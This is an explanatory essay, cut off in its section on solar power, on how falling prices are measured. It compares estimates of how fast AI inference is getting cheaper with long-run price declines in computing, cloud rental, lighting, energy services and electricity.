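# The falling price of computing, energy and information, and whether AI services will follow

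## How a falling price is measured

A calculation, an hour of artificial light and a long-distance telephone call all cost many times less today than they did a few generations ago. Some of these declines later slowed or reversed, and electricity is still metered, although an American official predicted in 1954 that it would become "too cheap to meter". Services based on artificial intelligence (AI) are now getting cheaper too, and their prices may be falling faster than any of these did, or much more slowly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price falls 13-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a fall of about 40% a year. The two estimates cover different periods and sets of products, and they also define "the price" differently.

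### What an AI service sells

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Most customers pay for inference, which means running the trained model to produce an output. Sellers measure inference in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of one. They usually list one price per million tokens the customer sends in and a higher price per million tokens the model produces. Researchers who want a single figure combine the two prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the input price three times the weight of the output price, so a model priced at $2 for input and $8 for output counts as $3.50.

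A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score models, such as GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect little markup on open-weight models, because any number of sellers can offer the same one.

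### Cost, price and spending

People use "the cost of AI" for three different amounts. The seller's cost is what a company spends on chips, power and staff to deliver the service. The posted price is what the company asks per unit. The buyer's total spending is the price the buyer actually pays per unit, multiplied by the number of units bought.

Prices and costs can change at different rates. A company may sell below cost to win customers, or hold its price while its costs fall. Buyers may also pay less than the posted price. Zhu uses list prices and notes that they leave out bulk discounts and private agreements with large firms. If those discounts grew, the prices buyers paid fell faster than the list prices did.

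Spending can rise while the unit price falls. Suppose an insurer pays an AI service $1 for each claim form it checks, and sends 1,000 forms a month. A year later the price is 20 cents, so it is now worth checking the letters and receipts as well, and the insurer sends 10,000 documents a month. The unit price has fallen by 80%, but the monthly bill has doubled from $1,000 to $2,000.

The choice of unit also affects the result. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. If an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, the question costs one cent. If a newer reasoning model costs $4 per million tokens but uses 10,000, the question costs four cents, even though the price per token has fallen by 60%. Epoch AI therefore left reasoning models out of its comparison of prices per token. Gundlach and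 colleagues instead multiply the number of tokens a model uses on a benchmark by the price per token. On that measure, the price of achieving a given score fell quickly, while the cost of running the newest frontier models rose.

A subscription has no visible unit. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee and asks as many questions as the plan allows. The Federal Reserve note *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) describes how customers may use the AI features more, which increases the seller's computing bill and leads the seller to raise the fee. Official statistics then show a price increase, even though part of the increase reflects greater use.

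### Real prices and constant quality

A real price is a price corrected for general inflation. The usual measure of inflation in the United States is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index (CPI), which tracks what urban consumers pay for a basket of goods and services. The CPI rose 6.5% from December 2021 to December 2022, so a service that cost $10 at both dates became about 6% cheaper in real terms. Over a century this correction can outweigh all other changes in a price, but it hardly matters for a price that falls 13-fold in a year, because 6.5% inflation would only make the real fall 13.8-fold.

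Changes in quality are much harder to correct for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives the example of a $250 television with a 27-inch picture tube that is no longer sold and is replaced in the sample by a 42-inch plasma set at $1,250. Comparing the two prices directly would show a 400% increase. The Bureau instead uses a regression, a statistical fit of television prices to screen size, display type and other features, to estimate that the plasma set would have sold for about $1,345 one period earlier, and so records a fall of 7.1%.

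A quality-adjusted price is the price of a constant level of performance. Price lists do not show it, so analysts have to estimate it, and the estimate depends on the method they use.

### Three methods, one set of prices

In a hypothetical market, three AI models appear in successive years. Model A scores 50 out of 100 on a benchmark, Model B scores 70 a year later, and Model C, a small, cheap model, scores 60 the year after that. The prices below are for 1,000 answered questions, and the last three rows show each method's result.

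| | Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | $10 | $9 | $9 |
| Model B | 70 | – | $12 | $12 |
| Model C | 60 | – | – | $3 |
| Matched-model index | | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Hedonic index | | 100 | 90 | 59 |
| Threshold price (score of 50 or more) | | $10 | $9 | $3 |

A matched-model index compares each product only with itself. From year 1 to year 2, only Model A has two prices, and it got 10% cheaper. From year 2 to year 3, Models A and B both have two prices, and neither model's price changed. Model C has no earlier price for comparison until year 4, so the index never counts its low starting price as a fall. The index shows a total fall of 10%.

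A matched-model index tracks the prices of the same products over time. Barbarino and colleagues explain that it can still capture quality improvements if competition forces sellers to mark down the old version when a better one comes out, until the discount matches the value of the new features. The index misses the improvement when sellers leave old prices alone. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, found that Intel did this with its computer chips. In 2015 it introduced a chip at $182, and in 2017 it brought out a faster replacement at the same price. A strict matched-model index would have stayed flat however good the new chips were.

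The effect on official figures can be large. The matched-model index of US microprocessor prices fell by an average of 33.66% a year between 2000 and 2009, and by 6.28% a year afterwards. Sawyer and So (2017), in *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, attribute the slowdown to a change in how one major producer set its prices. The same gap between methods appears for personal computers, where *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to Pc's* reports steep declines on a hedonic index and, on average, no decline on matched-model ones. AI seems to be a market of this type, since Zhu finds that new models tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

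A hedonic index uses a regression, as in the television example, to separate changes in price from changes in quality. In the version that Adams and Sawyer describe as current practice for US microprocessor prices, the statistician fits

ln *p* = α + β*q* + δ + ε

to all the prices at once. Here *p* is a product's price at a given date and *q* its quality, which for AI may be a benchmark score. The coefficient β is the value that the market puts on quality, δ takes a separate value for each date after the first, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The change in δ from one date to the next is the change in log price at constant quality.

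With three models, one can do this by hand. In both year 2 and year 3, Model B scores 20 points more than Model A and costs a third more. Model C's score is halfway between the other two, so its price does not affect the slope of the fitted line, and 20 extra points add a third to the price in the regression. Restating every price at a score of 50 turns Model B's $12 into $9 and Model C's $3 into about $2.60. The geometric mean of the restated prices is $10 in year 1, $9 in year 2 and $5.95 in year 3, a total fall of 41%.

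That figure gives every model equal weight, including any that hardly anyone buys. It also depends entirely on the scores. If Model C's developer had trained it on the test questions, the 60 would overstate what the model can do, and the index would be wrong as a result.

The threshold price is the lowest price of reaching a fixed score at each date. Epoch AI takes the models that reach the chosen score in order of release, keeps each one that is cheaper than all those before it, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the remaining prices. In the invented market, the price of a score of 50 goes from $10 to $9 to $3, a fall of 70%. The size of the fall depends on the threshold. No model reaches 60 in year 1, but the price of that score then falls from $12 in year 2 to $3 in year 3, or 75%, while the price of a score of 70 does not fall.

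The same six prices yield a fall of 10%, 41% or 70% because each figure measures something different. The price falls 10% for a customer who never switches models and 70% for one who always switches to the cheapest model that passes the test, provided the test covers what that customer needs. Epoch AI warns that it may not, because benchmarks leave out useful features such as speed and developers can tune a model to the test. The 41% is closer to an average over everything on sale, which is nearer to what a national statistician wants.

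### Converting between rates

Studies report their results as yearly factors, percentages, halving times or log rates, and the formulas that connect these are short. If a price falls by a factor *f* each year, then:

- the yearly percentage fall is 1 − 1/*f*
- the fall over one quarter is 1 − 1/*f*^(1/4)
- the log rate, meaning the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price, has the size ln *f*
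- the halving time in years is ln 2 / ln *f*, or 0.693 divided by the log rate.

The 13-fold fall leaves one thirteenth of the price after a year, so the yearly fall is 92%. The fourth root of 13 is about 1.90, which makes the quarterly fall 47%. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by that of 13 (2.56) gives 0.27 of a year, so the price halves about every 3.2 months.

Zhu's hedonic estimate is a log rate of 0.51, which means the price falls by a factor of *e*^0.51, or about 1.67, each year. That is an annual decline of 1 − 1/1.67, or 40%, which halves the price in about 16 months. The table also includes his matched-model rate of 0.07 for the same market, as well as a price that halves every two years.

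| Yearly factor | Yearly fall | Log rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 92% | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| 1.67 | 40% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| 1.41 | 29% | 0.35 | 2 years |
| 1.07 | 7% | 0.07 | 10 years |

Percentages are a poor guide when prices fall fast. Falls of 92% and 99% look similar, but the first is a 13-fold fall and the second is 100-fold. Percentages also can't be added across periods. Four quarterly falls of 47% sum to 188%, yet they leave about 8% of the original price. Log rates avoid this problem because they do add up, both from year to year and across the separate causes of a decline.

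### What would have to stay constant?

The last property helps a forecaster work out what would have to stay constant for a past price trend to continue. The price of an AI task can be written as the number of computations it takes, times the seller's cost per computation, times the seller's markup. The log rate of the price is then the sum of the log rates of these three factors, and the trend continues only if that sum stays constant.

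Suppose that better methods and chips together cut the cost of a task threefold every year. Suppose also that a new competitor pushes the price from four times cost to twice cost in the first year, and down to cost in the second. The price falls sixfold in each of those years, so a line fitted to it shows a steady decline. In the third year, the price can fall only threefold unless sellers accept losses, and no one could have predicted this slowdown from the earlier prices alone, because the technology is still improving as fast as before.

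The unit being priced also has to represent the same thing from year to year. A benchmark score that represented useful work in one year may represent much less once developers have learned to train for it, and the price of reaching it could keep falling long after buyers stopped caring about it. Roodman and Bye leave open whether their trend will continue. Zhu is more direct about his own estimate, writing that a rate fitted to so short and uneven a period "supports no forecast of later ones".

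## The price of computing since the nineteenth century

AI services run on computers, so the price of computing is part of their cost. Economists' record of that price is among the longest they have for any price, and the decline it shows is among the steepest. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimates that computers improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Nearly all of that gain came after 1945, and the price fell more than three times as fast in some decades as in others.

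### Clerks and computers on one scale

Nordhaus measured computer power relative to manual calculation so that he could compare a clerk working by hand with a supercomputer. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 seconds. He gathered price and performance data for 253 devices.

The evidence on the early devices is thin. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and performance for 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine needed a minute and a half for work that took nine minutes by hand, but the company had a commercial interest in the result. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, an abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, against 120 for the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The champion was about four and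 a half times as fast as manual calculation, but the lowest Japanese abacus licence required only about 10% more speed than manual work.

Later machines did far more than add, so he changed the test as he went along and linked each new one to the last. The early machines he rated mostly by the time they took to add. A formula by the computer scientist Hans Moravec connects them to electronic computers:

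power = (6 + log₂ *M* + *W*/2) / ((7*A* + *B*)/8)

Here *M* is the machine's memory, *W* is the number of binary digits it handles at once, and *A* and *B* are the times it takes to add and to multiply. The top line approximates the information that one operation delivers. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the standard clerk, this is about 16 seconds. For machines built between the Second World War and about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts the time a computer spends on input and output. For recent machines he used scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body whose tests include data compression, chess and weather modelling.

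An index that chains together different tests could accumulate large errors over a century and a half. As a check, a colleague timed a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The machine's performance was 470 billion times that of manual calculation by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index, so the index seems reliable, at least for plain arithmetic.

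The price of a unit of computing includes the yearly cost of owning the machine, at 10% interest and 10% depreciation, and the cost of running it. A million seconds (278 hours) of manual calculation cost about $458 in 2006 prices. By 2006, a computer did the same amount of calculation for about $6 × 10⁻¹¹. In Nordhaus's detailed results, speed rose by a factor of 2.05 trillion and the real price fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion. Relative to wages, which rose faster than other prices, the price fell by a factor of 73 trillion.

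### The break in the 1940s

The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus estimated that the shift from slow to fast progress came in 1944, although the data cannot distinguish that year from the years close to it. Around that time, engineers were developing relay and vacuum-tube machines and the idea of a stored program.

He also fitted a line to the logarithm of the real price and let its slope change every ten years. The table gives his log rates, with the yearly falls and halving times they imply.

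| Period | Log rate | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.01 | 1% | – |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 46% | 14 months |

The rate at which the price of computing fell before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the fastest decade the price fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, far less than the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye report for AI. Zhu's log rate of 0.51 for AI is well within the range of the post-war decades. The units in these comparisons differ, because the computing figures track the price of an operation and the AI figures track the price of a benchmark score.

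Forecasters who extended the trend from the slow decade of 1975–1985 would have been badly wrong. They would have expected computing to become about nine times cheaper by 1995, but it became about 1,700 times cheaper. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, and its timing is uncertain because a second method in the same study places it in the 1960s and 1970s.

Other compilers get similar long-run figures. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares three series of instructions per second per dollar, which have grown tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s. But two of the three draw on Moravec's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A series based on floating-point operations, the arithmetic of scientific computing, grew tenfold only every 7.7 years.

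### What a count of operations leaves out

People bought computers to run payrolls, keep records and print bills, and calculation was only part of that work. The Shape of Code blog post *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* objects that the cost of an operation reflects the processor and its working memory but omits storage and input and output equipment, which made up most of the cost of some systems. The economist R. J. Gordon built a hedonic index for mainframes, the large computers used by big organisations, that accounts for more of the machine. His quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983, while Nordhaus's rates for the same years compound to a factor of about 90,000. Some of the gap may come from the smaller, cheaper machines in Nordhaus's sample, but prices clearly fell much less for a firm that needed a whole mainframe than for a physicist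 who needed only calculations.

Nordhaus concedes much of this. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), compares rating a computer by instructions per second to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. Modern benchmarks are better, but none weights tasks by their economic importance. SPEC's test for scientific computing gave a simulation of quarks the same weight as image recognition. Two benchmarks that tested the same 30 personal computers over 11 months showed performance per dollar improving by 24% and 38% a year, and the publishers could not explain the difference.

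Nordhaus nevertheless thinks that his index understates the fall, because no one could have bought today's computing tasks a century ago at any price. He may be right, but the size of the fall doesn't establish how much it was worth to buyers. As computing got cheaper, people used it for things that mattered less to them, and Nordhaus expects that the value of an extra calculation fell about as fast as its price. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so for decades even very fast progress in computing affected only a very small part of the economy.

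### How smaller transistors lowered the cost

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. Manufacturers make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, and a wafer goes through the same steps however many chips it holds. The cost of a chip therefore depends heavily on how many working chips each wafer yields.

According to *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017), the industry counts a new generation of technology when the smallest feature on a chip becomes 30% narrower, which cuts the area of each component by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, took 2.9 years per generation from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. By 2014, a component took up about one 400,000th of the area it had needed in 1969.

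Suppose a wafer costs $5,000 to process and holds 250 chips, and dust ruins 50 of them. The 200 good chips cost $25 each. In the next generation the same design needs half the area, so the wafer holds 500 chips. If dust still ruins 50, the 450 good ones cost about $11 each. Even if the new process raises the cost of the wafer to $6,000, each good chip costs only about $13.

Larger production runs lower the cost of each chip further. If a design and the equipment to make it cost $500 million, that adds $500 to each chip in a run of a million and $5 to each chip in a run of 100 million. Cheaper chips also attract more buyers, which makes larger runs possible.

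Shrinking transistors cannot explain all of the fall in the price of computing, because the price was already falling by about a third a year in the age of vacuum tubes. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later lengthened the doubling time. Nordhaus finds that from 1982 to 2001 performance grew 18% a year faster than this rule would imply, so rising transistor counts do not account for all of the later gains either.

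For a long time, smaller transistors also allowed chips to run faster. In the mid-2000s the heat became too hard to remove, and Intel began to put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. Many programs cannot use all the cores at once, so performance grew more slowly. According to Byrne and colleagues, SPEC scores rose by 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

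Smaller transistors also need less electricity per calculation. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the mid-1940s. Koomey later showed that after 2000 the doubling time for computers running at full load had grown to more than two and a half years. The slowdown matters most to owners of data centres, whose machines run day and night.

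### Chips since 2000

Sawyer and So attribute the slowdown in the official US microprocessor index to a change in one producer's pricing. Byrne and colleagues found such a change in Intel's list prices for 373 desktop processor models. Intel cut the price of every model launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but it cut the price of only about a fifth of those launched from 2010 to 2012 that soon. Outsiders cannot tell whether Intel really held its prices or gave large customers discounts that the lists omit, though one report put its rebates to the computer maker Dell at $4.3 billion for 2003–2007.

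Under either explanation, the list price of an ageing chip is a poor measure of what buyers were paying for computing. The three economists therefore prefer a hedonic index that uses prices only from each model's first four quarters on sale and measures quality by SPEC scores. The table compares this index's average yearly falls with those of other indexes.

| | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
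|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

An index based on technical features such as clock speed, memory and the number of cores shows a sharp slowdown after 2004, because clock speed stopped rising while Intel found other ways to make its chips faster.

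The official figure of 6% is almost certainly too low. The average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of slowing late in the period. The new chips were also getting better, so the price for a given level of quality must have fallen by more than 11% a year.

The 42% figure is less reliable. In the regressions for 2007 to 2012, a chip that scored 10% higher sold for about 28% more, so the index treats a chip with twice the performance as worth six times the price. If performance doubles and the price stays the same, the cost per unit of performance falls by half, but this index falls by more than 80%. That would be right for a buyer who needs one very fast chip, but it overstates the saving for a buyer who can spread the work over many slower ones.

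Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, use the simpler measure, cost per unit of performance, and extend the record to 2022. They link three generations of SPEC tests for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers, into one series and match the scores to launch and retail prices. They also cover graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and which AI developers use heavily. Their rates, converted to average yearly falls in real cost, are as follows.

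| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 28% | 17% |
| CPUs and GPUs combined | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| Official index of chip prices | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The combined row weights the two kinds of chip by their shares of computing in the world's 500 leading supercomputers. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much ordinary users rely on GPUs. When they assume instead that the GPU share started at 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, the combined fall after 2015 is only about 4% a year. If the share grew by 30% a year, the fall is about 17% a year.

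They conclude that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly and slowed only from the mid-2010s. Their figures suggest the slowdown began earlier, since CPU costs fell only half as fast after 2005. They chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the trend could change, so their method cannot date a slowdown precisely. Using data from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts finds that the cheapest hardware was on course to become ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years. That is a fall of 13% to 21% a year, which was already slow compared with the 1990s.

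The 3% average fall for recent CPUs combines very different results. After 2015, the cost of running many whole-number tasks at once fell by 11% a year, while the cost of finishing a single floating-point task quickly rose by 15% a year. Without that last test, the average fall is about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of suitable machines, and that supply shortages after 2020 raised it further.

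Chip prices can also change for commercial reasons. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel caution against inferring changes in the pace of technology from changes in semiconductor prices or costs, even over moderately long periods.

### Renting computers by the hour

Most AI customers pay by use for time on someone else's machines instead of buying chips. The nearest precedent is cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet. Amazon opened its cloud business in 2006 and has posted prices online since 2009.

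Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, recovered those prices from archived web pages. For the basic service, computers rented by the hour, they collected 4,079 prices for 55 configurations. They ran a separate hedonic regression for each pair of neighbouring quarters, controlling for processor power, memory, disk space, operating system and region, and joined the results into an index. They built a similar index for rented databases. For storage they used a matched-model index, because the unit being priced, a terabyte, doesn't change over time.

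| Amazon service | Yearly fall, whole period | To end of 2013 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (from 2009) | 7% | 5% | 10% |
| Databases (from 2010) | 12% | 3% | 23% |
| Storage (from 2009) | 17% | 12% | 25% |

The price of computing did not change in 20 of the 31 quarters. The largest drop, 28%, came in early 2014, just as Microsoft began to post its cloud prices online. Google followed later that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon was responding to the competition. The timing fits, but this is a single episode, and new hardware arriving at the same time could also explain the drop.

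A matched-model index would have missed most of that drop, because Amazon replaced most of its old configurations with much better ones at roughly similar prices. Official statisticians faced the same problem with the US producer price index. When a new cloud service replaced an old one, they assumed that its price had changed by the average for similar products and made no specific allowance for a better processor or more memory. They switched to a hedonic method for microprocessors in 2018.

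The rental price fell far more slowly than the price of the chips. From 2009 to 2013, Amazon's price for computing fell by about 5% a year, while the hedonic index for desktop microprocessors fell by 42% a year and Coyle and Hampton's more conservative CPU measure fell by 19% a year over a somewhat longer period. A cloud provider also pays for buildings, electricity, networks and staff, which do not get cheaper nearly as fast. The index of Amazon's prices may also understate the decline, because it controls for a computer's specifications instead of its measured performance. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Amazon did not pass on all its savings until rivals appeared.

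The study, like Zhu's, uses list prices. A customer switching from pay-as-you-go to cheaper advance or bulk plans would have seen prices fall faster than list prices during the switch, but afterwards the two trends would probably have matched again.

The evidence of falling prices is weaker for later years. Coyle and Hampton find that quality-adjusted cloud prices in Britain fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new sellers entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s to 2022. They also cite work by M. Fleming, who found that the price US businesses pay for cloud services was broadly flat in recent years.

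If AI followed this pattern, list prices would stay flat for long stretches, then drop when a rival undercut them, even if costs were falling steadily. But AI sellers have faced more open competition from the start than Amazon did, because any host can offer an open-weight model. The slow fall in Amazon's early prices may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

From the 1950s, firms sold metered time on large shared computers. They prospered for decades because a bigger system cost less per user. The time-sharing industry collapsed once customers could buy their own personal computers.

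## The price of light, electricity, solar power and batteries

Electronic computers have existed for about eighty years, but records of what people paid for light and heat go back centuries. Economists can therefore follow the price of each service through several complete changes of technology. Over the long run, light and heat usually became cheaper much faster than the fuels that supplied them.

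### Pricing light instead of lamps

Households bought candles in 1800, later gas or kerosene, and then electricity. An index of candle prices ends when people stop buying candles, and an index of fuel prices misses improvements in lamps. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) avoids both problems by measuring the price of light itself, per lumen-hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so burning one for an hour supplies about 13 lumen-hours, which a household could also get from gas or electricity.

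Nordhaus measured some of the old light sources himself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kilograms of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the firelight with a light meter. An eggcup of sesame oil in a Roman lamp burned all day and gave a brighter light. The website HumanProgress lists his estimates of each lamp's lumens per watt. A sesame-oil lamp gives 0.06, an early gas lamp 0.25, an electric bulb of 1883 2.6, a filament bulb of 1990 14, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 68.

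Before adjusting for inflation, light in 1992 cost about one three-hundredth of its 1800 price, according to *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996), from the book that contains Nordhaus's study. The introduction also reports that the price of light fell by 3.6% a year relative to an index of fuel prices, which compounds to roughly 1,000-fold. Nordhaus estimates the error in a traditional index of lighting prices at between 900-fold and 1,600-fold. Such an index would therefore have risen three- to fivefold while the price of light fell 300-fold.

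Wages rose over those two centuries, so the price of light fell even further when measured in hours of work. The table shows how long the wages from 60 hours of work could pay for the light of a modern bulb, or for the same amount of light from an older source.

| Source of light | Light from 60 hours' work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, about 1800 | 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
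| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, about 1992 | 52 years |

From 1800 to 1992 the labour price of light fell about 45,000-fold, or 5.4% a year. The decline averaged about 13% a year between 1900 and 1920 and 4% a year over the next seven decades. The fivefold drop at the end comes from switching the calculation to a new kind of bulb. A household that kept its filament bulbs did not get this reduction, so the last figure is close to a threshold price.

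Nordhaus also estimated how much official statistics might understate wage growth if other goods had improved in similar ways. Officially, American real wages rose 13-fold from 1800 to 1992. Correcting for his low estimate of the error raises that to 40-fold, and correcting for his high estimate raises it to 190-fold. Charles Hulten, who commented on the study, applied these figures to average disposable income in 1991, which was about $17,200 per person. In 1991 dollars, an American in 1800 would have lived on $1,300 a year by the official figure, $430 by the low estimate and $90 by the high one.

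The last of these is hard to believe, but the price of a lumen-hour may still be right, because with light, as with computing, a 1,000-fold fall in price doesn't give the buyer 1,000 times the benefit. The lumen-hour also leaves out some improvements, since an electric bulb doesn't smell, drip or need its wick trimmed.

### Light, heat and power in Britain

Fouquet (2011), in *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy*, used seven centuries of British records on heat, power, transport and light to test whether light was a special case. He divided the price of each fuel by the efficiency of the equipment that used it. In the eighteenth century, a tonne of coal cost £145 in 2000 prices and a fireplace delivered about a tenth of its energy as useful heat, so a tonne's worth of useful heat cost £1,450. By the 1950s, coal cost £100 a tonne and the best fireplaces were nearly 30% efficient,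 so the same heat cost somewhat more than £300. He then averaged the prices across technologies, weighted by how much people used each.

The table gives his results for 1700 to 2000, with the yearly rates they imply.

| | Fall in price of energy | Fall in price of service | Yearly fall, service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1.1-fold | 5.1-fold | 0.5% |
| Power | 12.5-fold | 16.1-fold | 0.9% |
| Freight transport | 3.0-fold | 20.1-fold | 1.0% |
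| Passenger transport | 2.9-fold | 11.7-fold | 0.8% |
| Lighting | 9.0-fold | 5,830-fold | 2.8% |

In every row, the price of the service fell further than the price of the energy, and the price of light fell far more than that of any other service. Measured in logarithms, cheaper fuel accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the price of light, and more efficient lamps account for the rest.

The difference between light and heat has a physical explanation. *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005) puts the average efficiency of British heating at 11% in 1700 and 86% in 2000. If a fire already delivers a ninth of its energy as useful heat, heating can become at most nine times as efficient, at least with equipment that burns fuel. Candles wasted nearly all of their energy, so lighting could improve far more, from 27 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700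 to 25,000 in 2000.

Fouquet himself advises using these figures only for orders of magnitude. Many of the early prices come from a few institutions in the south of England. The 2005 study estimated that the price of power fell 56-fold after 1750, while the 2011 article estimated that it fell only 16-fold from 1700.

The prices of energy services such as heating did not always fall. Between 1950 and 1970, British households moved from coal to gas and electricity, partly because of the Clean Air Act of 1956. The average price of heating fuel tripled, and the price of heating rose by about half. Some of that increase paid for cleaner air, a benefit that the price per unit of heat does not reflect.

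People also used far more light as it became cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) reports that light in Britain in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, while each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore at most roughly doubled. Income per person rose 15-fold, so light took a much smaller share of income.

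### How electricity became cheaper

Electric light was a luxury at first. In 1900, according to Fouquet, electricity cost about 25 times as much as gas per unit of energy. Electric lamps were seven times as efficient as gas lamps, so electric light still cost more than three times as much as gaslight, and the owners of expensive homes, restaurants and theatres bought it for its novelty. By 1930, electricity cost five times as much as gas, but electric lamps were ten times as efficient as gas lamps, so electric light cost half as much as gaslight.

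Fouquet's price for electricity in 1900 works out at about 86p per kilowatt-hour in 2000 money. By 1950, energy for lighting was mostly electricity, and Fouquet and Pearson put its price at about 10p per kilowatt-hour. The two figures imply a fall of roughly 4% a year, but the studies correct for inflation differently, so the rate is imprecise. British electricity prices continued to fall until about 1970.

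Much of the saving came from burning less fuel for each kilowatt-hour. A steam power station boils water and uses the steam to spin a turbine, which drives a generator. Hotter steam lets the turbine turn a larger share of the heat into motion, up to a limit set by physics:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*c/*T*h

Here *T*h is the temperature of the steam and *T*c that of the cooling water, both measured from absolute zero (−273°C). With cooling water at 30°C, the limit is 42% for steam at 250°C and 63% for steam at 540°C. Real stations are well below the limit, but they also become more efficient as the steam gets hotter. Hot metal weakens, so engineers needed better steels to use hotter steam.

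Larger turbines lowered the cost of power stations. Doubling every dimension of a machine's casing increases its surface area fourfold and its volume eightfold, so the machine needs less material for each unit of output. A large turbine also needs only a few more operators than a small one.

Electricity companies also spread the cost of each station over more electricity by making better use of its capacity. Early companies sold electricity mainly for lighting, so much of their equipment stood idle during the day. Suppose interest and depreciation come to £60 a year for each kilowatt of capacity. If the station runs at full output for 1,500 hours a year, these costs add 4p to every kilowatt-hour. At 4,500 hours, they add 1.3p. Companies filled the idle hours by selling daytime power to factories and trams, and by linking towns whose demand peaked at different times.

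Using hotter steam and running plants for more hours could not lower costs indefinitely, because a steam turbine's efficiency has a physical limit and a year has only 8,760 hours.

### Solar modules and solar electricity

A solar plant burns no fuel, so nearly all of its cost comes from building and financing it. Analysts usually report a levelised cost, which is the cost of building, financing and running a plant divided by the electricity it will produce over its life, with later years counting for less. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency, puts the world average for new large solar plants at $408 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and $44 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. The cost fell by 89% over the period, or 14% a year. It fell by 20% a year from 2010 to 2015, 15% a year from 2015 to 2020 and 6% a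 year from 2020 to 2025. It barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

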